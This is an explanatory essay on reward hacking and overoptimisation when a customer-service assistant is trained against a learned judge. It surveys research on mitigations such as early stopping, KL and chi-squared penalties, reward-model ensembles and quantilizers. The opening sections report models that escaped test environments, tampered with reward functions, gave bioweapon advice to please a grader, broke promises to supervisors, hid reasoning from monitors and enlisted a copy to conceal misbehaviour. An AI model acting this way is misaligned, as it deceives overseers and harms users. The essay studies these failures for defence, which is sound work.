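There are good reasons to think that developers can reduce gaming itself and not only its visibility. According to The Decoder, AISI concluded that cheating depends substantially on training, including alignment training, and not only on a model's raw capability. In August 2026, Anthropic tested one likely cause by deliberately training a large Claude model on 80 real training environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable.

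The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores, and would take harmful actions to do so. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. It also gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The comparison with the earlier version is more informative, because the public models differ in many other ways. This comparison is good evidence that exploitable environments can cause reward-seeking. However, another AI model simulated all the consequences of the agent's actions, and no normal training run would consist only of environments chosen for their faults.

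Anthropic also found that alignment training can substantially reduce reward hacking and reward-seeking. It says cleaning its training environments is a major reason its production models are less dangerous than the experimental one. But some faulty environments remained, either because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms or because the faults went undetected. In a separate assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased over time in its production models, but admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

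A falling rate could also mean that models have become better at recognising what a test rewards. Højmark and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two explanations. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker and a model that follows the developer's intentions act alike, so their behaviour can't tell them apart. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one kind of behaviour and the developer wanted the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whether the model follows the grader or the developer.

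The researchers chose this method over describing the grader in a prompt because a capable model may disbelieve an odd claim or suspect that it is being tested. They made the grader's preferences conflict with those of a second authority because a model told only that graders like a certain style may infer that users like it too. To check the method, they applied it to three models that they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

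The main results concern versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
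|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents changed the odds by a factor of about 2 early in training and about 68 late in training. Without any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, which suggests that it already behaved as if completion was what counted. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also sided with the grader on style more often as training progressed, while its preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

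The 9% matters for interpreting low cheating rates because a version of o3 that broke its promise in most runs looked honest once it had learned that honesty earned the reward. Honesty probably does earn the reward in a test for cheating, so a strongly reward-seeking model that recognised the test might score very well. This doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 behaves this way, because the o3 versions had no safety training and Højmark and colleagues restrict their claims to the kinds of task they tested. But a low cheating rate alone can't distinguish such a reward-seeking model from one with no inclination to cheat.

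Looking for suspicious written reasoning is only a partial check. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Researchers found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit, and that this distinction grew during training. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Højmark and colleagues cite both results from Anthropic's reports. Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can also make the problem harder to detect because, as Rogero notes, the model can learn to hide that reasoning while it continues to cheat.

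METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated overtly and that OpenAI had detected and reported related incidents. But it wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

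A low cheating rate may also not hold in new settings, even if the model isn't concealing anything. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, an effect that tests of single agents would miss. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. The effect persisted when agents moved to a new problem with no shared record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

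The company should therefore not rely on a published cheating rate to decide whether its own judge is safe to optimise against. Training can teach the policy to exploit that judge's particular faults, even if the original model seldom cheated. To detect this, the company needs a measure of outcomes that the policy cannot alter, such as follow-up calls to a random sample of customers by someone who has not seen the judge's scores.

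## Overfitting to a surrogate compared with overfitting to data

Overfitting is the usual form of an old problem in machine learning, a high score that does not carry over to real use. A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples instead of patterns that also hold for new ones. Developers check for this by holding back some examples and scoring the model on them. The company can do the same by training its policy on some customer messages and running the judge on its replies to others, but a policy that passes this check can still serve customers badly.

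### The sampling gap and the surrogate gap

Three averages are enough to locate the failure:

- A is the judge's score on the messages the policy trained on.
- B is the judge's score on new messages.
- C is the true objective on those new messages, here the share of problems solved.

A − B is the sampling gap and B − C is the surrogate gap. Together they make up the whole distance between the training score and reality:

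A − C = (A − B) + (B − C).

The subtraction makes sense only if all three are on the same scale, and the judge's raw score has no natural zero. The company can fix this with old replies whose 30-day results it already knows. For each score, it calculates the share of problems the original model solved, then uses that share in place of the score. This makes B and C about equal for the original model, so any later gap comes from optimisation or from a change in the customers.

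The new messages must also come from the same stream as the training messages, or A − B will mix sampling error with the effect of changing streams. This limits what held-out data can reveal. Maier and colleagues mention an image model that had learned to associate insects with the leaves behind them and failed on unusual backgrounds. Held-out photographs from the same collection would not have revealed this problem, because they would have had leaves in them too.

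Suppose the company trains two assistants:

| Assistant | A | B | C | Sampling gap | Surrogate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Judge-pleasing | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

The memorising assistant made many passes through a few hundred messages and learned which fix went with which message. On new messages it often suggests the wrong fix, and the judge rightly gives those replies low scores. The judge-pleasing assistant learned that the judge overrates firm reassurance, which raises its scores as much on new messages as on old ones.

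If the company looks only at A and B, it will reject the memorising assistant and release the judge-pleasing one, which solves fewer problems. Holding back more messages wouldn't help, since it would only measure the 0.90 more precisely. The company needs outcomes to expose the fault, and 100 are enough: the standard error of C is then about 0.05, so a surrogate gap of 0.29 is easy to detect. But 100 outcomes for each assistant could not reliably show which one is better, because the difference of 0.07 between them is about as large as its standard error. Checking a judge for a large fault therefore takes far fewer outcomes than ranking two similar policies.

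Lambert draws the same distinction in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a lecture from a course on training language models. In overfitting, the training and held-out scores measure the same task on different data. In overoptimisation, the model does get better at the surrogate, including on validation data. Lambert calls this a measurement problem rather than a generalisation problem.

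| | Overfitting to data | Overfitting to a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Too few distinct cases for how closely the policy fits them | The score rewards something other than the true objective |
| Symptom | A is high, B and C are low | A and B are high, C is low |
| Test | The same score on new cases | Outcomes on new cases |
| Remedy | More cases, or a looser fit to them | A better surrogate, or less optimisation of it |

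A surrogate gap does not by itself mean that optimisation has done harm. In the Gaussian example, the best of 100 drafts had only half the quality its score suggested but was still far better than a random draft. In *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, Sohl-Dickstein (2022) similarly uses "overfitting" to mean that the surrogate comes out better than the goal, not that the goal gets worse in absolute terms. To find out whether optimisation has done harm, the company has to compare C with the original model's C. If the original solved 55% of problems, both assistants are improvements. If it solved 65%, the judge-pleasing assistant is worse than the original.

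### The judge's own sampling error

The contrast is less clear when the surrogate is a learned model, because that model was also trained on a finite sample. Part of its error comes from the particular comparisons the staff happened to make. Lambert's lecture lists a reward model's overfitting to its training set among the sources of overoptimisation.

Imagine a judge trained on unlimited comparisons by the same staff, and let B* be the score it would give to the same replies. The surrogate gap then has two parts:

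B − C = (B − B*) + (B* − C).

If B* is 0.72 for the judge-pleasing assistant, then 0.18 of its surrogate gap is due to a shortage of labels. The other 0.11 is due to what the labels record, and more labels of the same kind won't remove it. This split assumes the judge is large enough to represent the staff's preferences. A judge that is too small has a further error, which Maier and colleagues call approximation error. Reducing that error requires a larger model instead of more data.

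Reward models trained by Gao and colleagues learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. To test whether the models lacked labelled data or only training steps, the researchers ran a small experiment comparing four passes through 2,000 comparisons with one pass through 8,000, which takes the same number of steps.

| Training data | Loss on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
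| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

Pure guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The three extra passes barely lowered the loss compared with a single pass and made no difference to the gold score after optimisation, while the additional comparisons improved both substantially. The researchers chose these sizes to fall on either side of the point where reward models begin to learn, so the contrast is probably sharper than it would be elsewhere. Still, the result shows that a lack of distinct judgements can limit a reward model even when there is enough computation.

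The experiment provides no evidence about B* − C, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues note that human labellers may choose an option that only appears to match what they want.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the gap between human approval and correctness. They used human approval to train language models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems, then asked people with limited time to judge whether the answers were correct. Training raised approval more than correctness. The researchers could see this difference because both tasks have answers that someone can check. The company's staff can't see it because they only read two drafts and never learn what happened to the customer.

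More labels can make this part of the problem worse. Suppose the staff prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 60% of the time. A judge that follows the majority of their comparisons will favour the wrong answer 60% of the time with one comparison, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. A policy can exploit this mistake more easily when the judge has many labels, because the judge then makes it more consistently.

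Testing on new users doesn't necessarily help either. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse almost anything its users said, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's account, the training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on benchmarks, and the users who tried it in a comparison with the old version preferred it. That comparison used new conversations with real people, but it measured approval again. Expert testers had said that the model "felt off", but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users, that could have confirmed their impression.

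### Control scores in molecule design

Researchers in drug design have tried to measure how much of a surrogate gap comes from sampling. A generator proposes molecules, and a classifier trained on laboratory results scores how likely each one is to act on a chosen protein. The generator searches for molecules with high scores. The true objective is a useful drug candidate, and testing whether a molecule is one requires making it.

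Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, set out to show how such systems fail in ways that standard metrics miss. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe the central experiment and reproduce it. Renz and colleagues split each dataset into two halves and trained three classifiers of the same type:

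- The optimisation model, trained on one half, supplied the score that the generator maximised.
- The model control learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the other half.

All three were random forests, collections of decision trees whose score is the share of trees that vote "active". A molecule that scores high on the optimisation model but low on the model control must get its high score from quirks of one particular forest. If it scores low on the data control, its score may also depend on quirks of one half of the data. A and B are the same number here because the generator answers no messages and every molecule it proposes is new. The controls measure the part of the surrogate gap that comes from the classifier's own sample.

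Renz and colleagues tested three generators on datasets for three proteins, with ten runs of each. The optimisation score kept rising, but both control scores ended up much lower than it and sometimes fell. The gap was larger for the data control, according to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a set of notes on the paper. The generated molecules also resembled the half of the data used to train the optimisation model more than the other half. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting biases in the classifier, and recommended stopping optimisation once the control scores stop rising.

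Langevin and colleagues questioned this argument's assumption that the three classifiers agree about ordinary molecules, so that any disagreement about generated ones must come from the generator. They held back 10% of each dataset, added close chemical relatives of those molecules to get smoother estimates, and found that the classifiers already disagreed about them. Among the highest-scoring held-out molecules, the optimisation and data control scores differed by about 0.3 on average. For one protein, EGFR, the top held-out molecules had optimisation scores between 0.5 and 0.6 and control scores below 0.2. A generator that only found more molecules like those would produce the same divergence.

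They then used the held-out molecules to predict the control scores at each stage of the search from the optimisation scores reached by then. The actual control scores never fell below the 95% range of these predictions. The small size of the datasets largely explains why. The EGFR dataset had 842 molecules, of which 40 were active, so each classifier saw about 20 active examples. Classifiers trained on so little data can have similar overall accuracy and still disagree about which molecules are best.

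Langevin and colleagues also built two tasks on which the classifiers did agree. For one, they paired similar molecules and put one molecule from each pair in each half. For the other, they used forests with more trees and made each tree less sensitive to single examples. When they ran the same generators on these tasks, the large gap between optimisation and control scores disappeared. However, they had also changed the starting point of the search from a general chemical database to the held-out molecules, so the better classifiers may not fully explain this result.

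I think the two papers disagree less than they seem to. If classifiers disagree most about their top-scoring molecules, picking those molecules selects for one classifier's errors, which is the regressional effect. Renz and colleagues observed the result of this effect, and Langevin and colleagues showed that it is enough to explain the divergence, though they note that this doesn't prove the generators exploited nothing else. Their reply shifts the place to look for a fix from the search to the data and the classifier.

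But agreement between the scores did not make the molecules useful. Even on the two improved tasks, one generator produced structures with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains of sulphur–sulphur bonds, which no chemist would want as a drug. Langevin and colleagues conclude that diverging scores and poor molecules are largely independent problems. In the terms used here, they had removed most of B − B* but left B* − C, because none of the classifiers had data on whether a molecule was stable or could be made. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, a 2025 review, still lists both problems: scoring functions leave out part of what matters, and generators exploit the functions' biases.

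The company could copy this design by training two judges on separate halves of its comparisons and optimising against only one of them. Lambert describes Anthropic doing this with two 52-billion-parameter preference models. The company should first compare the two judges on ordinary drafts, especially the highest-scoring ones, since judges with the same overall accuracy could still give their top scores to different drafts. One drawback is that each judge is trained on only half the labels. Also, if staff preferred confident wrong answers in both halves of the data, both judges would score those answers highly, and comparing the judges would not reveal the error.

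A check for overfitting can itself be an imperfect surrogate. Benchmarks for molecule generators include a novelty score, meant to detect generators that copy their training data. Renz and colleagues built a trivial generator, AddCarbon, which takes a training molecule and inserts one carbon atom at a random position. It got a perfect novelty score because the benchmark penalises only exact copies. It also scored 0.871 on a measure of how closely the output as a whole resembles real molecules, close to the best trained generator's 0.913.

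### Using the same test set repeatedly

A held-out set effectively stops being held out once people have used it to make enough decisions. Suppose the company tries 50 versions of its assistant's instructions on the same 400 messages. Each version would solve 70% of problems in the long run, but their scores on these messages vary by chance. The standard error of each score is 2.3 percentage points, and the best of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, so the winner will appear to solve about 75%. B has then become another A, even though nobody trained on the test messages.

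The inflation grows faster when each attempt builds on earlier results. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the best of 101 sets of random answers will get about 54% right. If somebody instead scores each set, reverses every answer in the sets that got less than half right, and then answers each question by majority vote, the combined answers will get about 60% right. With 1,001 sets, they will get about 79% right. On new questions, the same method still gets 50%. Each score gives a little information about the correct answers, and the majority vote combines it. A team that adjusts its system after every test run does something similar by accident, though far less efficiently.

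This is a mixed case because the decisions also select for errors in the scoring. Suppose that, after a year of adjustments, the company's assistant scores 0.85 on the old test messages and 0.79 on fresh ones, but solves only 70% of the problems in the fresh ones. Of the 0.15 gap between the old score and the actual solution rate, 0.06 comes from reusing the test set and 0.09 from the judge. New test messages would correct only the 0.06.

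Public leaderboards have had trouble with overfitting to the surrogate, which new questions don't fix. Lambert gives the example of AlpacaEval, on which a language model judges chat answers. In 2024 a model with 7 billion parameters appeared to beat GPT-4 there, but the result did not hold up in real use. Long answers were scoring too well, and the maintainers eventually added a correction for length, which suggests that fresh questions alone would not have been enough.

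In April 2025, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick had come second on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers. This rank belonged to an experimental version tuned for those voters, which gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. When the version that Meta released was later ranked, it came far down the list. The tuning had matched the experimental version's answers to what voters liked. Memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation for its high rank, because voters write their own prompts.

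### Whether remedies for overfitting carry over

Sohl-Dickstein treats overfitting as one case of Goodhart's law. Somebody who wants an accurate image classifier can't train it on the test images, so they use other images. Accuracy is also hard to optimise directly because it moves in jumps, so they minimise a smoother loss instead. The training images and the loss are both surrogates. As training improves the score on these surrogates, the goal at first improves too, then stops improving, and often gets much worse. Sohl-Dickstein calls this last stage the strong version of Goodhart's law, and sees the same pattern when schools teach to standardised tests. Gao and colleagues also describe overfitting as a special case, in which the surrogate is the score on a finite sample.

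If the two failures are alike, machine learning's well-tested remedies for overfitting to data might also work for overfitting to a surrogate. Sohl-Dickstein's list includes surrogates that match the goal more closely, penalties for unusual behaviour, added noise, early stopping, and models with less capacity. He also suggests using these remedies outside machine learning. For example, a sought-after school could admit applicants partly at random, with odds that decline with their rank, so that small improvements in score would no longer be worth pursuing.

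Remedies that restrain optimisation also work fairly well against overfitting to a surrogate. They depend only on the surrogate and the goal staying close for a while, not on why the two later diverge. With early stopping, though, the company must watch real outcomes to know when to stop. For the judge-pleasing assistant, the held-out score would have kept rising long after results had begun to decline.

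Remedies that supply more data can replace overfitting to data with overfitting to the surrogate. If the company saw only the memorising assistant's scores of 0.92 and 0.70, it would sensibly collect many more customer messages and train again. Memorising fixes would then no longer work, and the policy would have to learn something general. If the easiest general lesson is that the judge overrates reassurance, the policy will become the judge-pleasing assistant. The held-out score would rise by 20 points, which would look like a complete cure, but the share of problems solved would fall by 7 points.

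When the scoring is right and only the sample is small, the highest-scoring reply to each training message is a good reply. A policy can therefore get a perfect training score and also do well on all other messages, and more training messages help to identify that policy. When the scoring is wrong, the highest-scoring reply may be bad, as with the 400-word reply in the length example, and adding more messages doesn't change that.

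The same reasoning applies to the most surprising remedy on Sohl-Dickstein's list, making the model much larger. In his illustration, three models learn a curve from the same 10 points. The model with 4 parameters is too simple to pass through every point but follows them smoothly. The model with 10 parameters has just enough to pass through every point, but it swings wildly between them. The model with 10,000 parameters passes through every point and stays smooth between them. Extra capacity works here because fitting the points does not conflict with following the true curve.

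Where the judge's score conflicts with the customer's interests, a more capable policy does not resolve the conflict and may find it sooner. Sohl-Dickstein accepts this for institutions, and calls it "a terrible idea" to make them blindly better at pursuing misaligned goals, so his view is closer to the objection than the general claim suggests. For the company, it matters which model gets the extra capacity. Training a judge to predict the staff's choices is ordinary learning from examples, so a larger judge and more comparisons can both bring B closer to B*, but they cannot reduce the gap between B* and C.

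## Limiting optimisation when no new outcomes are available

For the first 30 days after changing its assistant, the company has no outcomes for the new replies. It can still limit how far training or selection optimises the judge's scores, using those scores, the original model and whatever it already knows about how well the scores track solved problems.

### Early stopping

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from the geometry of visit frequencies. The rule needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the surrogate's direction and the true reward's. Suppose the next step of training makes an angle φ with the surrogate's direction. Its angle with the true reward is then at most φ + θ, and if that sum is below 90 degrees, the step can't lower the true reward. This condition is the same as cos φ > sin θ. The developers can measure cos φ, because it is the surrogate's gain per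 unit of distance divided by the gain from moving straight in the surrogate's own direction. So Karwowski and colleagues stop training as soon as

(surrogate gain per unit of distance) / (largest possible gain per unit) < sin θ.

In the earlier case, the surrogate points due east and the true reward points 60 degrees north of east. When the path meets a face running south-east, the ratio drops from 1 to 0.71, below the threshold of sin 60°, or 0.87, so training stops before the true reward falls. Training would also stop at a face running north-east, where the ratio is also 0.71, although continuing would have raised the true reward. If the company had wrongly believed that θ was at most 30 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.5, and training would have continued along the south-east face and lowered the true reward.

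In the paper's simulations, the rule prevented every decline when θ was correct, but it also gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The researchers recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. If θ is too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

The company would struggle to find the angle θ because it depends on every action in every situation, including replies that the original model never writes. Old outcomes therefore can't bound it. Visit frequencies are also hard to estimate in large systems. The rule is more useful for showing what safe stopping requires than for running on a language model.

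### KL penalties

The usual alternative is to train against the judge with a penalty for drift, maximising

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the strength of the penalty. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the surrogate score but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened. The researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. PPO, the algorithm they used, also has a built-in restraint on moving away from recent versions of the policy. That restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

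The formula for the best policy under the penalty helps to explain the result. If the score is the true reward plus an error, the formula becomes

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × e^(true reward/β) × e^(error/β).

A point of error therefore raises a reply's probability as much as a point of true reward. Halving β squares the factor by which an error multiplies a reply's relative probability. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, conclude from this that the loss from using a surrogate grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. The loss can't keep growing indefinitely if the true reward has a limited range, and they ran no experiments on reward hacking. But the exponential weight on errors follows directly from the formula.

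*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. The penalty guarantees few exploits only if they are rare in the original policy and the divergence is also small. Suppose one reply in 10,000 exploits the judge at the start. A divergence of 0.1 nats then allows up to 2.3% of replies to do so, 2 nats allows 28%, and 9.2 nats allows all of them. Choosing the best of 20 drafts also produces a divergence of about 2 nats, yet at most 0.2% of the chosen replies can be exploits, so the same divergence can carry very different risks. Kwa and colleagues showed that when the error is heavy-tailed, even a tiny divergence may not be safe.

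Some developers have stopped using the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models, which dropped it for tasks where fixed rules check the answer. It slows training and may not improve results. Ackermann and colleagues propose a different penalty:

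average score − γ × (size of the score's gradient)².

The gradient measures how quickly the average score changes as the policy's parameters change. The idea is that exploits often sit on sharp peaks in the score, where a trivial change to a reply, such as odd formatting, changes its score greatly. If the true reward varies smoothly between similar replies, part of such a peak must be error. In one experiment, a small model learned school mathematics from an AI judge that had the correct answers. The true reward collapsed just as the gradient grew, and the new penalty prevented the collapse. The new penalty also did better than a KL penalty in training on human preferences and with rule-based mathematics rewards.

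These results are encouraging, but the supporting theory assumes continuous actions, and a language model chooses among discrete words. The method also targets only sharp errors. The scores of a judge that adds points for length, as in the earlier example, have no sharp peak, and Ackermann and colleagues do not claim that their penalty would keep a policy away from a broad region that the surrogate overrates.

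### Chi-squared penalties and a guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* ties the strength of the penalty to a measurable property of the surrogate: its correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that a reference policy visits, where r is assumed to be positive. In one of the paper's examples of reward hacking, designers reward high average speed in a traffic simulation because, in ordinary driving, it is associated with short journey times. The optimised cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway speeds up while the cars on the ramps wait.

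The guarantee takes only a few steps. Rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Then

surrogate = r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × error,

where the error also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Optimisation may raise the average error, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it can't raise it by more than √χ². Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, is

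χ² = average, over what the new policy does, of (new frequency / reference frequency − 1).

Rearranging gives

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in surrogate − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

The paper therefore proposes maximising the surrogate minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the surrogate's original standard deviation. Unlike most of the results on picking the highest score, this one does not assume that error and quality are independent.

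Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak and work out the exact worst case. They split the true reward into a part that follows the surrogate and a remainder, which gives

gain in true reward ≥ r × gain in surrogate − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in surrogate)²).

The company could apply either formula to best-of-n, for which χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Suppose the correlation among drafts for one message is 0.8 and the scores are normally distributed. Gains below are in standard deviations.

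| Drafts | Gain in judge's score | Guaranteed gain, *Correlated Proxies* | Guaranteed gain, Liu and colleagues | Gain if the error is Gaussian and independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −2.13 | −1.93 | 2.01 |

Both guarantees are highest at around five drafts. With 100 drafts, the true gain could be anywhere from a large improvement to a large loss, and the scores look the same in either case.

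Chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. Raising a reply's probability from one in a million to 1% adds 0.09 nats to the KL divergence but 100 to χ². The proposal also compares how often the policies reach each situation, as well as which actions they take there. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each decision, because the surrogate counted insulin's cost. Over time, the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but they can differ greatly for agents that take many steps.

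The table gives the median true reward in four of the paper's test environments, where higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visit frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 |

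The glucose result is a substantial improvement, and close to the −43.4 that training on the true reward achieved. The chatbot result is much weaker evidence that the χ² penalty works better than the KL penalty, since the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 between training runs with the KL penalty.

Liu and colleagues then trained policies against their exact worst case in five environments. These policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with the original χ² method, and their results varied less when the correlation changed. Their penalty is also more sensitive to the quality of the surrogate. With the surrogate's standard deviation set to 1, the weight on divergence relative to the surrogate rises from 0.48 to 2.29 when r falls from 0.9 to 0.4. In the original method, it rises from 0.44 to 0.92. But Liu and colleagues still have to choose r.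 The company can estimate an overall correlation from old replies and their outcomes, but it can't directly measure the correlation among drafts for the same message because each customer received only one reply.

### Ensembles of reward models

Instead of limiting the policy, the company could train several judges and trust a draft only if they agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five judges score two drafts:

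| Draft | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| B | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 9.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 | −3.58 |

One judge's error is enough for draft B to win on the mean, but A wins on the other two measures.

The experiments used five small reward models, trained on the same data from different random seeds, and a larger model as the gold standard. With best-of-n, the gold score did not decline at up to 12,500 drafts under either the minimum or the variance penalty, even after the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels. With those noisy labels, it did decline under the mean. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than a single model's with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation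 but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

This setup favours ensembles because the researchers reversed labels at random and treated the gold model's preferences as correct, so the labels contained no systematic mistake for all five models to learn. In terms of the earlier split, ensembles can reduce B − B*, the error from having a finite sample of comparisons, but not B* − C, the error in what the comparisons record.

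Suppose each judge's error combines a part that all judges share, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and an independent part, with a standard deviation of 0.8. One judge's total error then has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five judges lowers it to 0.70, but no number of judges can bring it below 0.6. Similarly, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean approaches the policy that the average judge would produce, including that judge's biases. Using the judges' lowest score instead of their mean doesn't help either when they all overrate the same reply.

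In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much the reward models in an ensemble agree. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each for every task, giving 25 per task and size. The 25 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Yet on two of the three tasks, reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half of the time about which of 16 drafts was best. Reward models that share a pretrained model agree more often, so their agreement is less informative.

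When best-of-n selection used an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models, the chosen summaries beat the original policy's summaries in 90% of comparisons. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and averaged 85.3% for single models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. When the researchers instead used a different language model that had not seen those data, they found more reward hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

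Even the more varied ensembles failed to prevent several kinds of gaming. About 8% of the preferred answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. On a task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

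Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the members of an ensemble tend to disagree about close calls, where the evidence conflicts, but can all be confidently wrong about outputs unlike their training data. In the length example, if five judges each fit a straight line to drafts between 50 and 150 words long, all five will give a 400-word reply a very high score. Their disagreement would reveal little about the danger, even though the reply is far longer than any draft the staff compared.

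### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a method that directly limits how much more common any output can become. It ranks actions from a trusted distribution by surrogate score and picks at random from the top fraction q. The company could treat its original model as the trusted distribution. With q = 0.01, it would generate 1,000 drafts and send one of the top ten at random.

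Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions below the cut-off get probability 0. Those above it keep their relative odds, and since they made up a share q of the original probability, each one's probability is divided by q. (An action exactly at the cut-off may get less.) So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let harm(a) be any measure of harm that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by it and adding up over all actions gives

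expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D.

The bound holds even if nobody has defined or measured the harm. With q = 0.01, expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If one original draft in 100,000 invents a refund policy at a cost of £2,000, the expected cost is 2 pence per reply. Quantilization can raise it to at most £2, and only if every such draft scores in the top 1%. If 2% of the original drafts were harmful, the bound would be useless, because harmful drafts could fill the top 1%.

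MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, says that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. A strategy that gave some action a probability above D(a)/q would break the bound if all the harm came from that action. The best strategy within the bound therefore gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the bound allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

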